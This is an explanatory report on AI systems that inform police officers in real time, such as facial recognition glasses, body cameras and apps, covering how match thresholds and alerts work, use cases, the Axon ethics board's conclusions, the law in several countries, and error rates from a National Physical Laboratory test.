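# Requirements and tests for AI that informs police officers in real time

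## What officer-facing AI systems do

An officer-facing AI system is software whose output reaches a police officer during an encounter with a member of the public. The output may be text on smart glasses, a voice from a body camera, a vibration, or a picture on a phone. For decades officers have been able to radio a control room and ask about a name or number plate. The newer systems usually start from a camera image, so the officer doesn't need a name, and some run continuously without anyone asking.

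The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes a real case in which police stopped a 15-year-old whom they believed to be missing. He would not say who he was, so they identified him with a phone app and took him to safety. Because the app is meant for people who cannot or will not give their name, officers mostly use it when the easiest way to check for a wrong answer, asking the person, has already failed.

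### From the camera to the officer

A facial recognition system goes through several steps to match a face to a name, and a fault at any step can affect what the officer sees on the screen.

A camera first captures an image. An officer with a phone can ask someone to stand still and face the light, whereas a body camera or a pair of glasses records whatever is in front of a moving officer, often at an angle and sometimes at night. Software then locates the face. A well-built system also checks that the face is large, sharp and well lit enough to use, and turned towards the camera. A system without this check will compare the image even if it is too blurred to use.

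The software then reduces the face to a set of numbers that describe its features and compares them with the numbers for each face on a watchlist, the set of reference faces that the police have loaded. Each comparison produces a match score, which measures how similar the two face images are. A score shown as a percentage is easy to misread as the probability that the images show the same person. For weapons and behaviour, the software uses classification instead, because nobody has a reference picture of, for example, the particular knife. It has learned from labelled examples and gives the image a score for a category such as "handgun".

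If the match score is above a set value, called the match threshold, the system raises an alert, a message that it has found a possible match. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the people on the watchlist but also wrongly flags more people who are not on it, and raising the threshold has the opposite effect. In Britain, the police who use the system choose the threshold.

A person may review the alert before anybody acts on it. In British live operations, officers on the ground receive the camera image and the watchlist image side by side, and decide whether the two match before they approach the passer-by. In other arrangements, the only reviewer is the officer already face to face with the person, who has much less time. In the last step, the officer receives a coloured box, a name or a tone, and then lets the person pass, asks a question, carries out a search or makes an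 arrest. Most of the benefit and most of the harm come from this last step, which a specification that stops at the alert leaves out.

### Four functions

Manufacturers tend to put several functions into one device and sell them under one name. They need separating, because they fail in different ways.

Identification systems try to determine who someone is, usually from the face. Number plate readers do this indirectly, by identifying a vehicle from which the officer infers the driver, and that inference may be wrong. Detection systems try to determine whether an object such as a weapon is present. Both kinds of result can be checked fairly soon afterwards, an identity through fingerprints or documents and a weapon through a search.

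Risk scoring is harder to check. The software assigns a person a danger level, or a label such as "agitated", based on past records, facial expression or pulse. If officers detain a man with a high score and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the score was wrong or the detention prevented something. The fourth function, advice on words or actions, ranges from translating a sentence to suggesting that the officer step back and wait for a colleague. Its quality depends on the whole situation, including whatever is out of the camera's view, and good advice can become wrong within ten seconds.

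A buyer cannot judge one function of a system from evidence about another. Glasses that recognise faces well, for example, may be useless at finding weapons.

### Three ways to search for a face

Police also use the phrase "facial recognition" for three different practices. Live facial recognition continuously compares passing faces with a watchlist. It scans everyone who walks by, almost all of whom are of no interest to the police. In British operations, the system blurs the faces of people who do not match and deletes their biometric data at once. In officer-initiated facial recognition, which the British guide calls operator-initiated, an officer starts a search on one particular person, as with the missing boy. Retrospective searches come after a crime. A trained operator takes an image from a security camera or a doorbell, receives a list of the most similar custody photographs, and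 decides whether any of them is a match. An investigator then makes further checks. Retrospective searches are not officer-facing in the sense used here, because no street encounter is under way, although the underlying software may be much the same.

Facial recognition glasses could scan a whole crowd or search for one face when the wearer gives a command. An order for "facial recognition glasses" therefore doesn't specify whose faces the police will scan, which is probably the most important thing about the glasses.

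Testers measure live systems with two rates. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that correctly raise an alert. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that wrongly raise one. The two rates cover different groups of people, so a single "accuracy" figure obscures the difference between them.

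### What police use and what they plan

Phone apps are the best documented form. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use one, and the British guide's other examples include a suspected shoplifter who gave false details and a drunk man who could not speak, whom officers took home once they had his address. At least 13 forces in England and Wales have also used live facial recognition, from vans or from cameras on lampposts. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs a face or captures fingerprints without contact, and the app searches state and federal databases, one of which holds more than 270 million biometric records (Gioino, 2026, *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech*). Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that the app was used more than 100,000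 times between June 2025 and January 2026. Local police are beginning to get similar tools. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported a plan to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status by face. Some local officers already had access to an ICE app by June (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

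Police smart glasses are further along in China than anywhere else. In Tianjin, police wear a model developed by the city's own public security authorities. An officer there told the state newspaper China Daily that police used the glasses to identify an elderly man who could not give his name or address, and got him home within 20 minutes. The report, *Smart glasses upgrading police efficiency* (Yan, 2026), also describes officers outside a school using the glasses to pick out the number plates of parents who had registered to stop there. BCCCI's repost of the full article adds that traffic police in Jinyun county made roadside vehicle checks about 300 percent more efficient with smart glasses. *AI Smart Glasses for Police* (Red Hot Cyber, 2025) reports that traffic police in Changsha also have glasses for vehicle checks. *Chinese police are using facial-recognition tech to catch criminals*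 (Digital Trends) describes an earlier trial at a highway checkpoint outside Beijing, in which the wearer saw a warning sign when the software flagged somebody.

Identification through glasses is in use, but how accurate it is remains unclear. Yan quotes a Tianjin police official as giving a recognition accuracy of over 95 percent, while the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, attributes a figure of 99.5 percent to the same official. Neither account specifies whether the figure refers to faces, number plates or street signs, or which kind of error it counts.

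Delhi's police announced their glasses five days before the Republic Day parade of January 2026, and Yan's article confirms that they deployed them. *Delhi Police to Deploy AI Smart Glasses for Republic Day 2026 Security* (2026) reports that the glasses work with a phone that holds an encrypted, offline database of about 65,000 people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Delhi Police to Deploy AI Smart Glasses With Facial Recognition* reports that the system flags a face when similarity passes 60 percent. That figure is a match score on one supplier's scale, not a 60 percent chance that the face belongs to the person in the photograph. A senior officer promised that the software would recognise people from pictures 20 years old, and through masks, caps and make-up. These descriptions all predate the parade, and the officer's promise is not a test result. The News Minute's *First a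 prankster, now a policeman* (2026) reports that a senior Delhi officer wore smart glasses at a protest in July, though the sighting alone does not show what software was running on them.

American smart glasses for ICE agents are still only planned. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, asked for $7.5 million in its 2027 budget for a group of technologies that includes "operational prototypes of smart glasses", with delivery due in September 2027. Gioino also reports that the department said it had committed no federal funds to them. In *ICE Plans to Develop Own Smart Glasses*, an official told 404 Media that the glasses would supplement Mobile Fortify. People had already seen agents in at least six states wearing Meta's consumer glasses, and in August ICE agents were told in an official memo not to wear those at work (Bell, 2026, *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses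 while they work, official memo warns*).

Facial recognition on body cameras is at a similar stage. In September 2026, South Africa's state IT agency invited bids to supply the national police with body-worn and dashboard cameras (Guest, 2026, *Top ICT tenders*). The police want facial recognition on both kinds (Burt, 2026, *South Africa seeks facial recognition for police body, dashboard cameras*). The tender documents set no quantities, and van Rooyen (2026, *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition*) found no law governing such use. Within days, the country's Information Regulator took the view that South Africa's data protection act prohibits the feature by default (van Rooyen, 2026, *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules*). Police in Edmonton, Canada, have tested the feature, but only in silent mode, so officers on the street saw no alerts.

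There is much less evidence for uses other than identification, such as detecting weapons. Firstpost's *Delhi Police to deploy AI-enabled smart glasses with facial recognition* (2026) reports the police's claim that thermal imaging in the glasses would reveal concealed metal objects, but gives no results. A thermal camera records surface temperature, so at best it shows a patch where something under the clothing blocks body heat, and that object may be a phone rather than a knife.

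So far, risk scoring appears mostly in vendors' marketing. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that vendors at a Beijing police equipment fair in June 2026 advertised tools to assess a suspect's mental state and risk level. One firm, Tiandy, showed a camera that estimates heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen for up to six people in about ten seconds. Its claim of more than 90 percent accuracy applies to those vital signs, not to how dangerous a person is, and the company recommends the product for interrogation waiting areas, not the street. A video on Chinese social media appears to show Tianjin smart glasses labelling pedestrians' expressions "abnormal", but Chinascope's *Chinese Police Begin Using AI-Powered Smart Glasses* offers little beyond the video, so it only weakly supports a claim about routine use.

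Translation is the only kind of language help with an identified user. Xinhua's *China's smart glasses eyeing global market* (2025), which is largely about the industry's export prospects, reports that a patrol officer in Chengdu used it to give a lost foreign tourist directions within 30 seconds. Officers using translation still decide what to say, and none of the deployments above includes software that suggests what an officer should say or do next. The closest example is a hypothetical one that opens R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), in which a body camera at a county fair points out a possible missing girl by her red hoodie, brown hair and height.

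### What an alignment requirement is

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people actually want. In policing, those people include anyone officers stop. An alignment requirement is a testable statement of how the system must behave to serve the public purpose and respect the rights that limit police power. It does not set a target for a proxy such as the number of alerts, because any force can raise that number by lowering the alert threshold.

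A precise-looking requirement such as "the system shall recognise people with at least 95 percent accuracy" is useless, because a device that never raises an alert can meet it. If 1,000 people walk past a camera and one of them is on the watchlist, the device misses that person but is right about the other 999. Its accuracy is 99.9 percent, which is higher than either figure from Tianjin.

On the facial recognition glasses presented in Delhi, a green box means that the software has found no face in its database that scores above the match threshold. The person may be wanted and missed, or may have a record that the database lacks, so the officer who presented the glasses was wrong to say that the box "clearly indicates that the person has no criminal involvement". The requirement could read: "When no watchlist image reaches the match threshold, the device shows 'no match on this watchlist'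 and gives no information about the person's record or dangerousness." A tester can check this by walking volunteers past the camera, some on the list and some not, a few of them in caps and masks, and reading the display each time. The requirement protects the public from false statements about them and officers from false reassurance about someone the software has missed.

A system could meet this requirement and still be unfit for use. For example, a face recognition system might display a name the same way whether the image was a sharp portrait or a blurred profile, and the officer couldn't tell that the name from the blurred image was little better than a guess. A separate requirement about uncertainty is therefore needed to govern what the system tells the officer about the strength of the evidence.

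Escalation needs its own requirement because a correct alert can still do harm. In Delhi, a red box around a face means that the person has a criminal record. An old conviction is no reason to use force, yet an officer who sees the box may well approach more aggressively than the situation warrants. Better face matching would not prevent this, so the requirement has to address what the message leads officers to do.

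An average error rate can hide bias. The British guide acknowledges that, at some settings, some versions of the technology are more likely to misidentify people who are Black, Asian or female. If a force tests only the overall FPIR, the system can pass comfortably even when one group receives most of the wrong alerts. Only a separate limit for each group would expose the fault.

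## Deciding what the system may be used for

The buyer has to decide what the alerts are for before setting a sensible limit on wrong ones. A wrong alert may lead to a short conversation with an officer for one family and a night in a cell for someone else. A purpose such as "public safety" is too broad to base a limit on.

### Writing a use case

A use case is a short document that describes one purpose for the system. Finding missing children and arresting people on warrants need separate documents, even if the same glasses and software are used for both.

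The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) contains a method that buyers can use. Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had set up this board of outside advisers the year before. The members described a proposed use without fixing the details of the product, listed its benefits and then its drawbacks, and only then looked for design features that would improve the balance. They expected to repeat the steps because a design change can alter the benefits and drawbacks. They also expected to stop evaluating some proposals early, after finding no benefit.

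A use case for an officer-facing system needs five entries. It starts with the decision the output will inform, who makes it and when. The decision should be a specific choice, such as "whether to ask this person's name", rather than a general aim such as "improving officer safety". The board advised stating the problem as a public safety goal, because "law enforcement needs" can otherwise become an end in themselves.

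The next entry lists everyone affected, including all the people whose faces the camera scans, people who look like somebody on the watchlist, and whoever is standing beside them when the officer walks over.

The next step is to state the expected benefit over what officers would do without the system, with the evidence for it. One of the board's examples was a driver who has forgotten her licence. A face search could spare her a trip to the police station, which would be a real benefit, but the members could not establish how often police take drivers in for that reason. They did not think anyone could make an informed decision without that number.

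The harms of a false alert, a miss and a correct alert need to be assessed separately. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or registration rules. Even if the software identified all 86 correctly, more than nine in ten of the stops led to no such arrest. Some of those stops may have been useful checks, but the use case should specify beforehand whether such a check justifies a stop.

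The remaining entry states what an alert may and may not lead an officer to do. It can be hard to fill in. Edmonton's police drew up two watchlists for their body camera trial. The Daily Herald reports that one held 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant, and the other held 6,341 people with a "flag or caution" such as "violent or assaultive" or "escape risk". When an alert comes from the warrant list, the obvious next step is to check the warrant. An alert from the caution list gives the officer nothing definite to do except be warier of the person. If the people writing a use case cannot name a permitted action for alerts from a list, that list should not go into the device.

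### A missing child and an old warrant

The table gives the entries for two uses of a body camera or glasses that compare faces with a watchlist. A police force would need to add local figures.

| Entry | Missing child | Person with an old warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to speak to a child and check that they are safe | Whether to check a person's identity and warrant, and then arrest them |
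| People affected | Everyone scanned, children who look similar, and the adults with them | Everyone scanned, people who look similar, and the person named in the warrant |
| Expected benefit | Police find the child sooner than they would with a photograph and a description | Police bring to court a suspect who would otherwise have stayed free |
| Evidence needed | How many children the system finds that ordinary searches miss | Arrests by offence, and the share of listed warrants that are still valid |
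| Cost of a false alert | Usually a short conversation, sometimes an accusation against a parent | Detention or arrest of the wrong person |
| Cost of a miss | Possibly hours more in danger | Very little for a minor offence, perhaps another victim for a violent one |
| An alert may lead to | An approach, questions, and a call to the missing persons team | A check of identity, and a check that the warrant is still in force |
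| An alert may not lead to | A search, handcuffs, or warrant and immigration checks on the people with the child | Detention or force on the strength of the alert alone |

A missed match can do the child great harm, while an officer can usually clear up a wrong alert by talking, so a force can accept a lower match threshold and more wrong alerts. The Axon AI Ethics Board similarly saw good arguments for leaning towards false positives in searches based on Silver Alerts, which are American public notices about missing people, many of them elderly and with dementia. It worried more about false positives with a most-wanted list, because an alert prepares the officer for a hostile encounter with someone who may be innocent.

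In some cases, though, a wrong alert about a child can do serious harm. If the police believe a child has been abducted, the officer may take whoever is holding the child's hand for the kidnapper, and a father out with his own daughter could face an armed stop. Abduction therefore needs its own use case, with a stricter check before an officer treats the adult as a suspect. Some runaways have left home because of violence there, so child protection staff should be told of an alert before the family is.

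The device can also wrongly rule a child out. An officer who points it at the right child and sees no match may walk on. The no-match message must not suggest that this is a different child, for the same reason that Delhi's green box must not suggest a clean record.

The balance is different for an old warrant. According to the board, the vast majority of open warrants in the United States are for low-level offences with little bearing on public safety, and the databases contain large racial and economic disparities. In early 2019 New Jersey's Supreme Court dismissed nearly 790,000 of them, for offences such as speeding and parking violations. A device still using the previous month's list would have kept flagging people whose warrants had been dismissed. The public loses almost nothing when the system misses someone with such a low-level warrant, but a wrong alert can lead officers to handcuff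 an innocent person. In TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, the British minister Sarah Jones gives an outstanding parking fine as an example of what the technology should not be used for.

Using the system to find people wanted on warrants for serious crimes is easier to justify. The Home Office reports that fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the previous year. The arrests are evidence of a benefit, but the announcement does not break them down by offence or estimate how many of these people officers would have found anyway. The fall in crime is weaker evidence because the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

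The requirements should reflect these differences. For the child, one might read, "The entry leaves every device within one hour of the police closing the case." For the warrant, one might read, "The device raises an alert only for an offence on the approved list, and only if the court's records confirmed the warrant within the past 24 hours." The time limits are placeholders, but a tester can check both requirements with a dummy case and a dummy warrant. The two uses also need separate match thresholds, so a device with a single threshold for all its lists will be badly set for at least one of them.

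### What Axon's board concluded in 2019

The board had eleven members, whose backgrounds included computer science, policing and civil liberties. Axon chose the first members and paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each full meeting. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited declined to join. Even so, the board recommended that Axon avoid a product that some of its customers might well have bought.

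Besides the driver without her licence, the members considered missing people enrolled by their families and a short most-wanted list. They chose these as some of the less controversial uses, but found each more complicated than it looked.

They concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and that nobody should deploy it until it performed far better overall and equally well across races, genders and other groups. They preferred to discuss false positives and false negatives separately and to balance them according to the use. They refused to endorse any product that police could customise completely, since a tool sold for finding lost children could end up being used to serve parking warrants. They also wanted an open democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted the technology, and evidence of benefit before any company developed a product.

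Finally, they concluded that anyone weighing costs and benefits must start from how policing works in practice. For example, a rule that officers may scan a driver's face only with consent is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because many people do not feel free to refuse a police officer.

Axon accepted the advice, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. EFF, an American digital rights group, warned at the time that the company could still reverse its decision, and argued that this was why the country needed laws. Most of the board resigned in 2022 over a separate plan for drones armed with Tasers. In December 2025 Axon resumed testing facial recognition, starting in Edmonton.

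### Axon's principles of 2025

Smith (2025), Axon's founder and chief executive, set out six principles for the new work in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. He wrote that facial recognition had become significantly more accurate since 2019 and that oversight was clearer.

The board had made equal performance across groups a condition of deployment. None of the six principles includes that condition, although Smith promises a general focus on equity. He commits Axon to a very low chance of identifying the wrong person, even if the system then misses some people on the list. That choice is sensible for arrests but less suited to missing children, who are among the people he most wants the technology to find. The board had suggested balancing the two errors differently for each use, which would have avoided this conflict.

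The police have gained more control over the watchlist. Under Smith's principles, each agency sets its own list, using "clear and transparent processes". But the list determines whether the cameras are used to find kidnappers or people with unpaid fines, so an agency that controls it has much of the freedom the board wanted to withhold.

The board also wanted people to be able to object before a jurisdiction adopted the technology. Smith instead promises that Axon will work with agencies on how best to share information, which lets residents learn of a decision but gives them no say in it.

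The two documents are closer on benefits, since Smith accepts that these must outweigh the costs and risks. His evidence of benefits is thin so far. He cites a poll in which 78 percent of American adults thought facial recognition could help find missing people, but this measures what people expect of the technology, not what it achieves. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*, the Edmonton trial tested the equipment and not how officers would use it, so it could not provide the missing evidence.

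Under the heading "Higher bar for immediacy", Smith adds a point missing from the board's six conclusions, which is that standards for accuracy, oversight and review become stricter as use approaches real time. This is right in principle, because an officer in the street has less time to notice a mistake than an investigator at a desk, but it is hard to achieve. Smith allows the human reviewer to be either a remote expert or a trained officer in the field. The faster the alert has to arrive, the more likely the reviewer is to be the officer already facing the person.

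Few of the principles can be tested as written. The promise that a human will review every notification comes closest, since a tester can search the logs for alerts that led to action without a recorded review, though this search would miss a reviewer who approves everything. A tester can also check the promise to present every result as fallible by reading every screen. Smith also says that the system will immediately discard any face without a "meaningful resemblance" to someone on the list. A tester could check this once Axon gives a match score for "meaningful" and a number of seconds for "immediately".

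The other commitments don't set measurable limits that a device could be tested against. "Very low tolerance" needs a maximum false positive rate, overall and for each group. "Higher bar for immediacy" needs separate limits for each way of searching. A buyer could set one maximum rate for searches after a crime, a lower one for officer-initiated searches, and the lowest for continuous scanning, where a reviewer away from the encounter would also have to approve each alert.

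### Should police use it at all?

Some critics think no use case should be approved. In 2018 a coalition of campaign groups urged Axon's new board to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical for any purpose (Upturn, *Letter to Axon's AI Ethics Board on face recognition and body-worn cameras*).

Critics object to live facial recognition on body cameras even when it makes no mistakes. To find one person, the camera has to turn every face in view into biometric data. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* argues that people who pass or speak to an officer do not expect this and have not agreed to it. Some may avoid public events or decide not to ask the police for help. The worry is greater for body cameras than for cameras on lampposts, because officers wear body cameras into homes and while talking to frightened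 witnesses. It is hard to measure how many people stay away, because nobody records the crimes that victims choose not to report.

If scanning is itself the harm, greater accuracy makes it worse, because a more accurate system is better at following someone from a clinic to a political meeting. Axon's board accepted much of this argument in 2019, when it wrote that even accurate and fair technology would make it far easier for governments to watch their citizens.

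Supporters of limited use point out that officers without the system already look for wanted and missing people from photographs and memory, and sometimes stop the wrong person. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) argues for proportionate use, with general safeguards in an act of parliament and detailed rules for particular uses beneath it. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) propose sorting uses into tiers of risk and requiring independent approval in advance for the riskiest. On this view, a total ban would give up real benefits, such as getting the silent 15-year-old to safety, to prevent abuses that the law could prevent more precisely.

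Supporters can also reply that a system which deletes unmatched faces immediately keeps no record that anyone could use to trace people. Opponents answer that a later government could change the deletion setting or lengthen the watchlist, and that a passer-by cannot tell which setting is on. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* describes even the European Union's safeguards as vague and easy to get round.

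The objection to mass scanning is weaker when an officer uses face recognition to identify one person who cannot give a name. Opponents can still point out that consent means little in a police encounter, and that glasses that scan one face may need only a software update to scan every face.

This dispute depends on whether a scan that leaves no record harms anyone and whether limits last once police have the equipment, so better accuracy figures will not settle it. A force can at least provide evidence on whether limits last by regularly publishing the size of each watchlist and the offences on it. For now, the case for prohibition looks stronger for continuous scanning by officers on patrol than for an officer-initiated search to identify someone who is lost or unable to speak. Continuous scanning exposes everyone the officers meet, and nobody has yet shown what it adds. The officer-initiated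 search processes one face, and its benefit may be obvious within minutes.

### The law in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also use it to look for suspects in crimes on a fixed list, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

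The exceptions therefore cover a search for a missing child but not an old warrant for a minor offence. Even when an exception applies, the member state must have passed a law that permits the use, and the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They must also get approval from a court or an independent authority before each use. In an urgent case they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. No decision that harms a person's legal position may rest on the system's output alone.

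"Remote" in the Act refers to identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. This covers glasses that scan a crowd but may not cover a phone held up to a cooperative person, so a buyer needs legal advice on each way the device can search.

The ban has applied since February 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have delayed the Act's separate duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that the later date covers biometrics and law enforcement. A force that buys a permitted system before then should write these duties into the contract, because it cannot yet rely on the Act to impose them on the supplier.

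### The law in Britain

Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. Police in England and Wales rely on common law powers, within limits set by data protection, human rights and equality law. In Bridges v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to assess the effect on privacy properly, or to do enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

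The Metropolitan Police later adopted a more detailed policy, which the High Court upheld in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). Neither judgment makes it easy to put live recognition on an officer. A senior officer can approve a van's location in advance, but glasses go wherever the wearer goes, including into private homes. A use case for glasses would need to specify where the wearer must switch recognition off.

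The government consulted on a new law between December 2025 and February 2026. The Home Office's response of 4 November, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), promised a statutory framework and an independent oversight body that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police could use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence, which the Home Office explains as cases where officers "believe wanted people could be present in an area". In a large city that is true almost everywhere at almost any time, so the condition will restrict very little unless the law also requires evidence about particular people and places.

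The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police biometrics, makes a related complaint in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomes the plan but asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether each application is acceptable. He expects facial recognition to spread into body-worn video. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament, so a force buying a system now must work under existing law.

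### The law in the United States

The legal justification an officer needs to act on an alert depends on what the officer does. American police may approach anyone and ask a question if the person is free to leave. To detain someone briefly, they need reasonable suspicion based on specific facts, as the Supreme Court held in Terry v. Ohio (1968). An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard, which a valid warrant normally supplies for the person it names. An officer can therefore respond to an alert by talking to a possible missing child without any suspicion, but needs at least reasonable suspicion to hold a man because he resembles someone on a warrant list.

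The closest precedents concern number plates. In Kansas v. Glover (2020), a deputy checked a truck's plate, learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because the deputy could reasonably assume that the owner was driving. It added that contrary evidence could remove the suspicion, for example if the officer knew that the owner was in his sixties and saw a driver in her twenties.

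In that case the deputy had the right plate. In Green v. City and County of San Francisco (2014), a camera misread a woman's plate and flagged her car as stolen. Officers stopped her at gunpoint without first checking the plate by eye, and a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful. By the same reasoning, an unchecked face alert is probably a weak basis for detention. An officer has a much stronger basis after comparing the two pictures, looking for anything that does not fit, and confirming the warrant.

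American courts do less to discourage unlawful stops when the officer finds a warrant. In Utah v. Strieff (2016), an officer unlawfully stopped a man, discovered he had an old traffic warrant, arrested him and found drugs. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the drugs as evidence, largely because the warrant was valid and unrelated to the stop. A police force that wants to prevent speculative stops has to forbid them in the use case, because courts may still admit what officers find.

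Some states have restricted the equipment itself. Oregon and New Hampshire passed laws in the 2010s against using facial recognition on body camera recordings. California banned it on police body cameras under a 2019 bill, but the ban expired at the start of 2023. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* describes the bill, which the ACLU, a civil liberties group, sponsored. A law about body cameras may not cover a phone app, so a buyer has to check the statute's definitions and whether it is still in force.

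### Alberta and prior approval

Police and the privacy commissioner in Alberta disagree about whether police need a regulator's approval before trialling a system. Edmonton's police announced their body camera trial on 2 December 2025 and said they had sent a privacy assessment to the commissioner, Diane McLeod. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes press reports that her office received the assessment only that afternoon and warned that the trial might end before the review was finished. The police held that the law did not require her feedback at the trial stage, but McLeod said it did.

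Running the trial without alerts reduced the risk of false stops, but the cameras still scanned people who had not volunteered, which is the harm a privacy review exists to consider. A buyer can avoid the same dispute by requiring the supplier to keep face matching switched off, even in trials, until the regulator has replied in writing.

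## Setting the match threshold and working out what an alert is worth

Once a police force has decided what an alert may lead to, it has to choose the match threshold. The threshold sets the balance between misses and false alerts, and it affects how far an officer can trust an alert. That trust also depends on how many people on the watchlist pass the camera, which the manufacturer cannot control.

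### The formulas

Testers count one pass each time a person walks through the area where the camera can recognise faces. The rates are then simple fractions:

- TPIR = correct alerts ÷ all passes by people on the watchlist
- FPIR = false alerts ÷ all passes by people not on the watchlist
- Alert precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, divides the number of false alerts by the number of people who pass the camera. This gives almost the same result as dividing by only the people who are not on the watchlist, because hardly anyone in a crowd is on it.

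TPIR and FPIR describe the software at a given setting. An officer looking at an alert needs the precision, which also depends on the crowd. If q is the share of passes by people on the watchlist, then:

Alert precision = (q × TPIR) ÷ (q × TPIR + (1 − q) × FPIR)

When q is zero, precision is zero too, however good the software is.

An FPIR of 1 in 10,000 means that a passer-by who is not on the list has one chance in 10,000 of setting off an alert. This is easy to confuse with the chance that an alert is wrong, which can be much higher. If 10,000 people walk past and none of them is on the list, the system will raise about one alert, and that alert will be wrong.

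### Why a longer watchlist brings more false alerts

The software compares each passing face with every image on the watchlist, so each added image is another chance of a false match. Suppose p is the chance that the faces of two different people score above the threshold, and N is the number of images on the list. If the comparisons are independent:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p while N × p is small

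A list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. The growth slows once the FPIR is large, because one pass can raise at most one alert. TPIR hardly changes with the length of the list, because a wanted person resembles their own photograph equally well whether the list holds 1,000 other faces or 10,000.

In the formula, doubling the size of the watchlist has the same effect on the number of false alerts as doubling the number of people who pass. The formula therefore doesn't support the College of Policing's advice that false alerts depend greatly on how many people pass and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist.

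The effect is largest when an officer searches a national database. In the British test described below, p was about 1 in 100 million at a commonly quoted threshold, which is negligible for a list of 7,000. One database behind the American app Mobile Fortify holds more than 270 million biometric records. If all of them were faces, the same p would give a wrong match for more than nine in ten people who were not in it. Mobile Fortify's software and settings may be quite different, so this is not an estimate of its error rate. But a buyer cannot take a threshold that works for a short list and use it on a national one.

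### The Corsight test

The most useful public evidence on how the two rates change with the threshold is *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory ran the software on video from five police deployments in summer 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff.

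The video included 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) who mixed with the crowd and walked past the cameras about ten times each. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to log every walk, which gave 3,988 passes by people whose identity the testers knew. An estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked past, but the laboratory left them out of the analysis.

To measure TPIR, the laboratory added the volunteers' photographs to a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody images. To measure FPIR, it removed the volunteers' photographs, so any match with a volunteer had to be false. Few police watchlists are nearly that long, so the laboratory divided the measured FPIR by 10 and by 100 to estimate the rates for lists of 18,000 and 1,800.

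| Threshold | False alerts in the test | TPIR | FPIR, 180,000 images (measured) | FPIR, 18,000 images (estimated) | FPIR, 1,800 images (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 21 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 7 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 2 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 0 | 83.1% | 0.00% | below 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |

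The laboratory used a threshold of 55 for its summary because some police deployments have used that setting. At that threshold, the system found people on the list in 89 percent of their passes. With 18,000 images on the list, it would wrongly flag about 1 in 5,700 passes by everyone else.

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cuts the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to about a twenty-fourth of its starting value, while the true positive identification rate (TPIR) falls by only seven percentage points. As a rule of thumb, raising the threshold by 3.5 points halves the false alerts. At 63, the test produced no false alerts, but the system missed about one in six passes by people on the watchlist. At 50 and below, false alerts were unevenly distributed across demographic groups.

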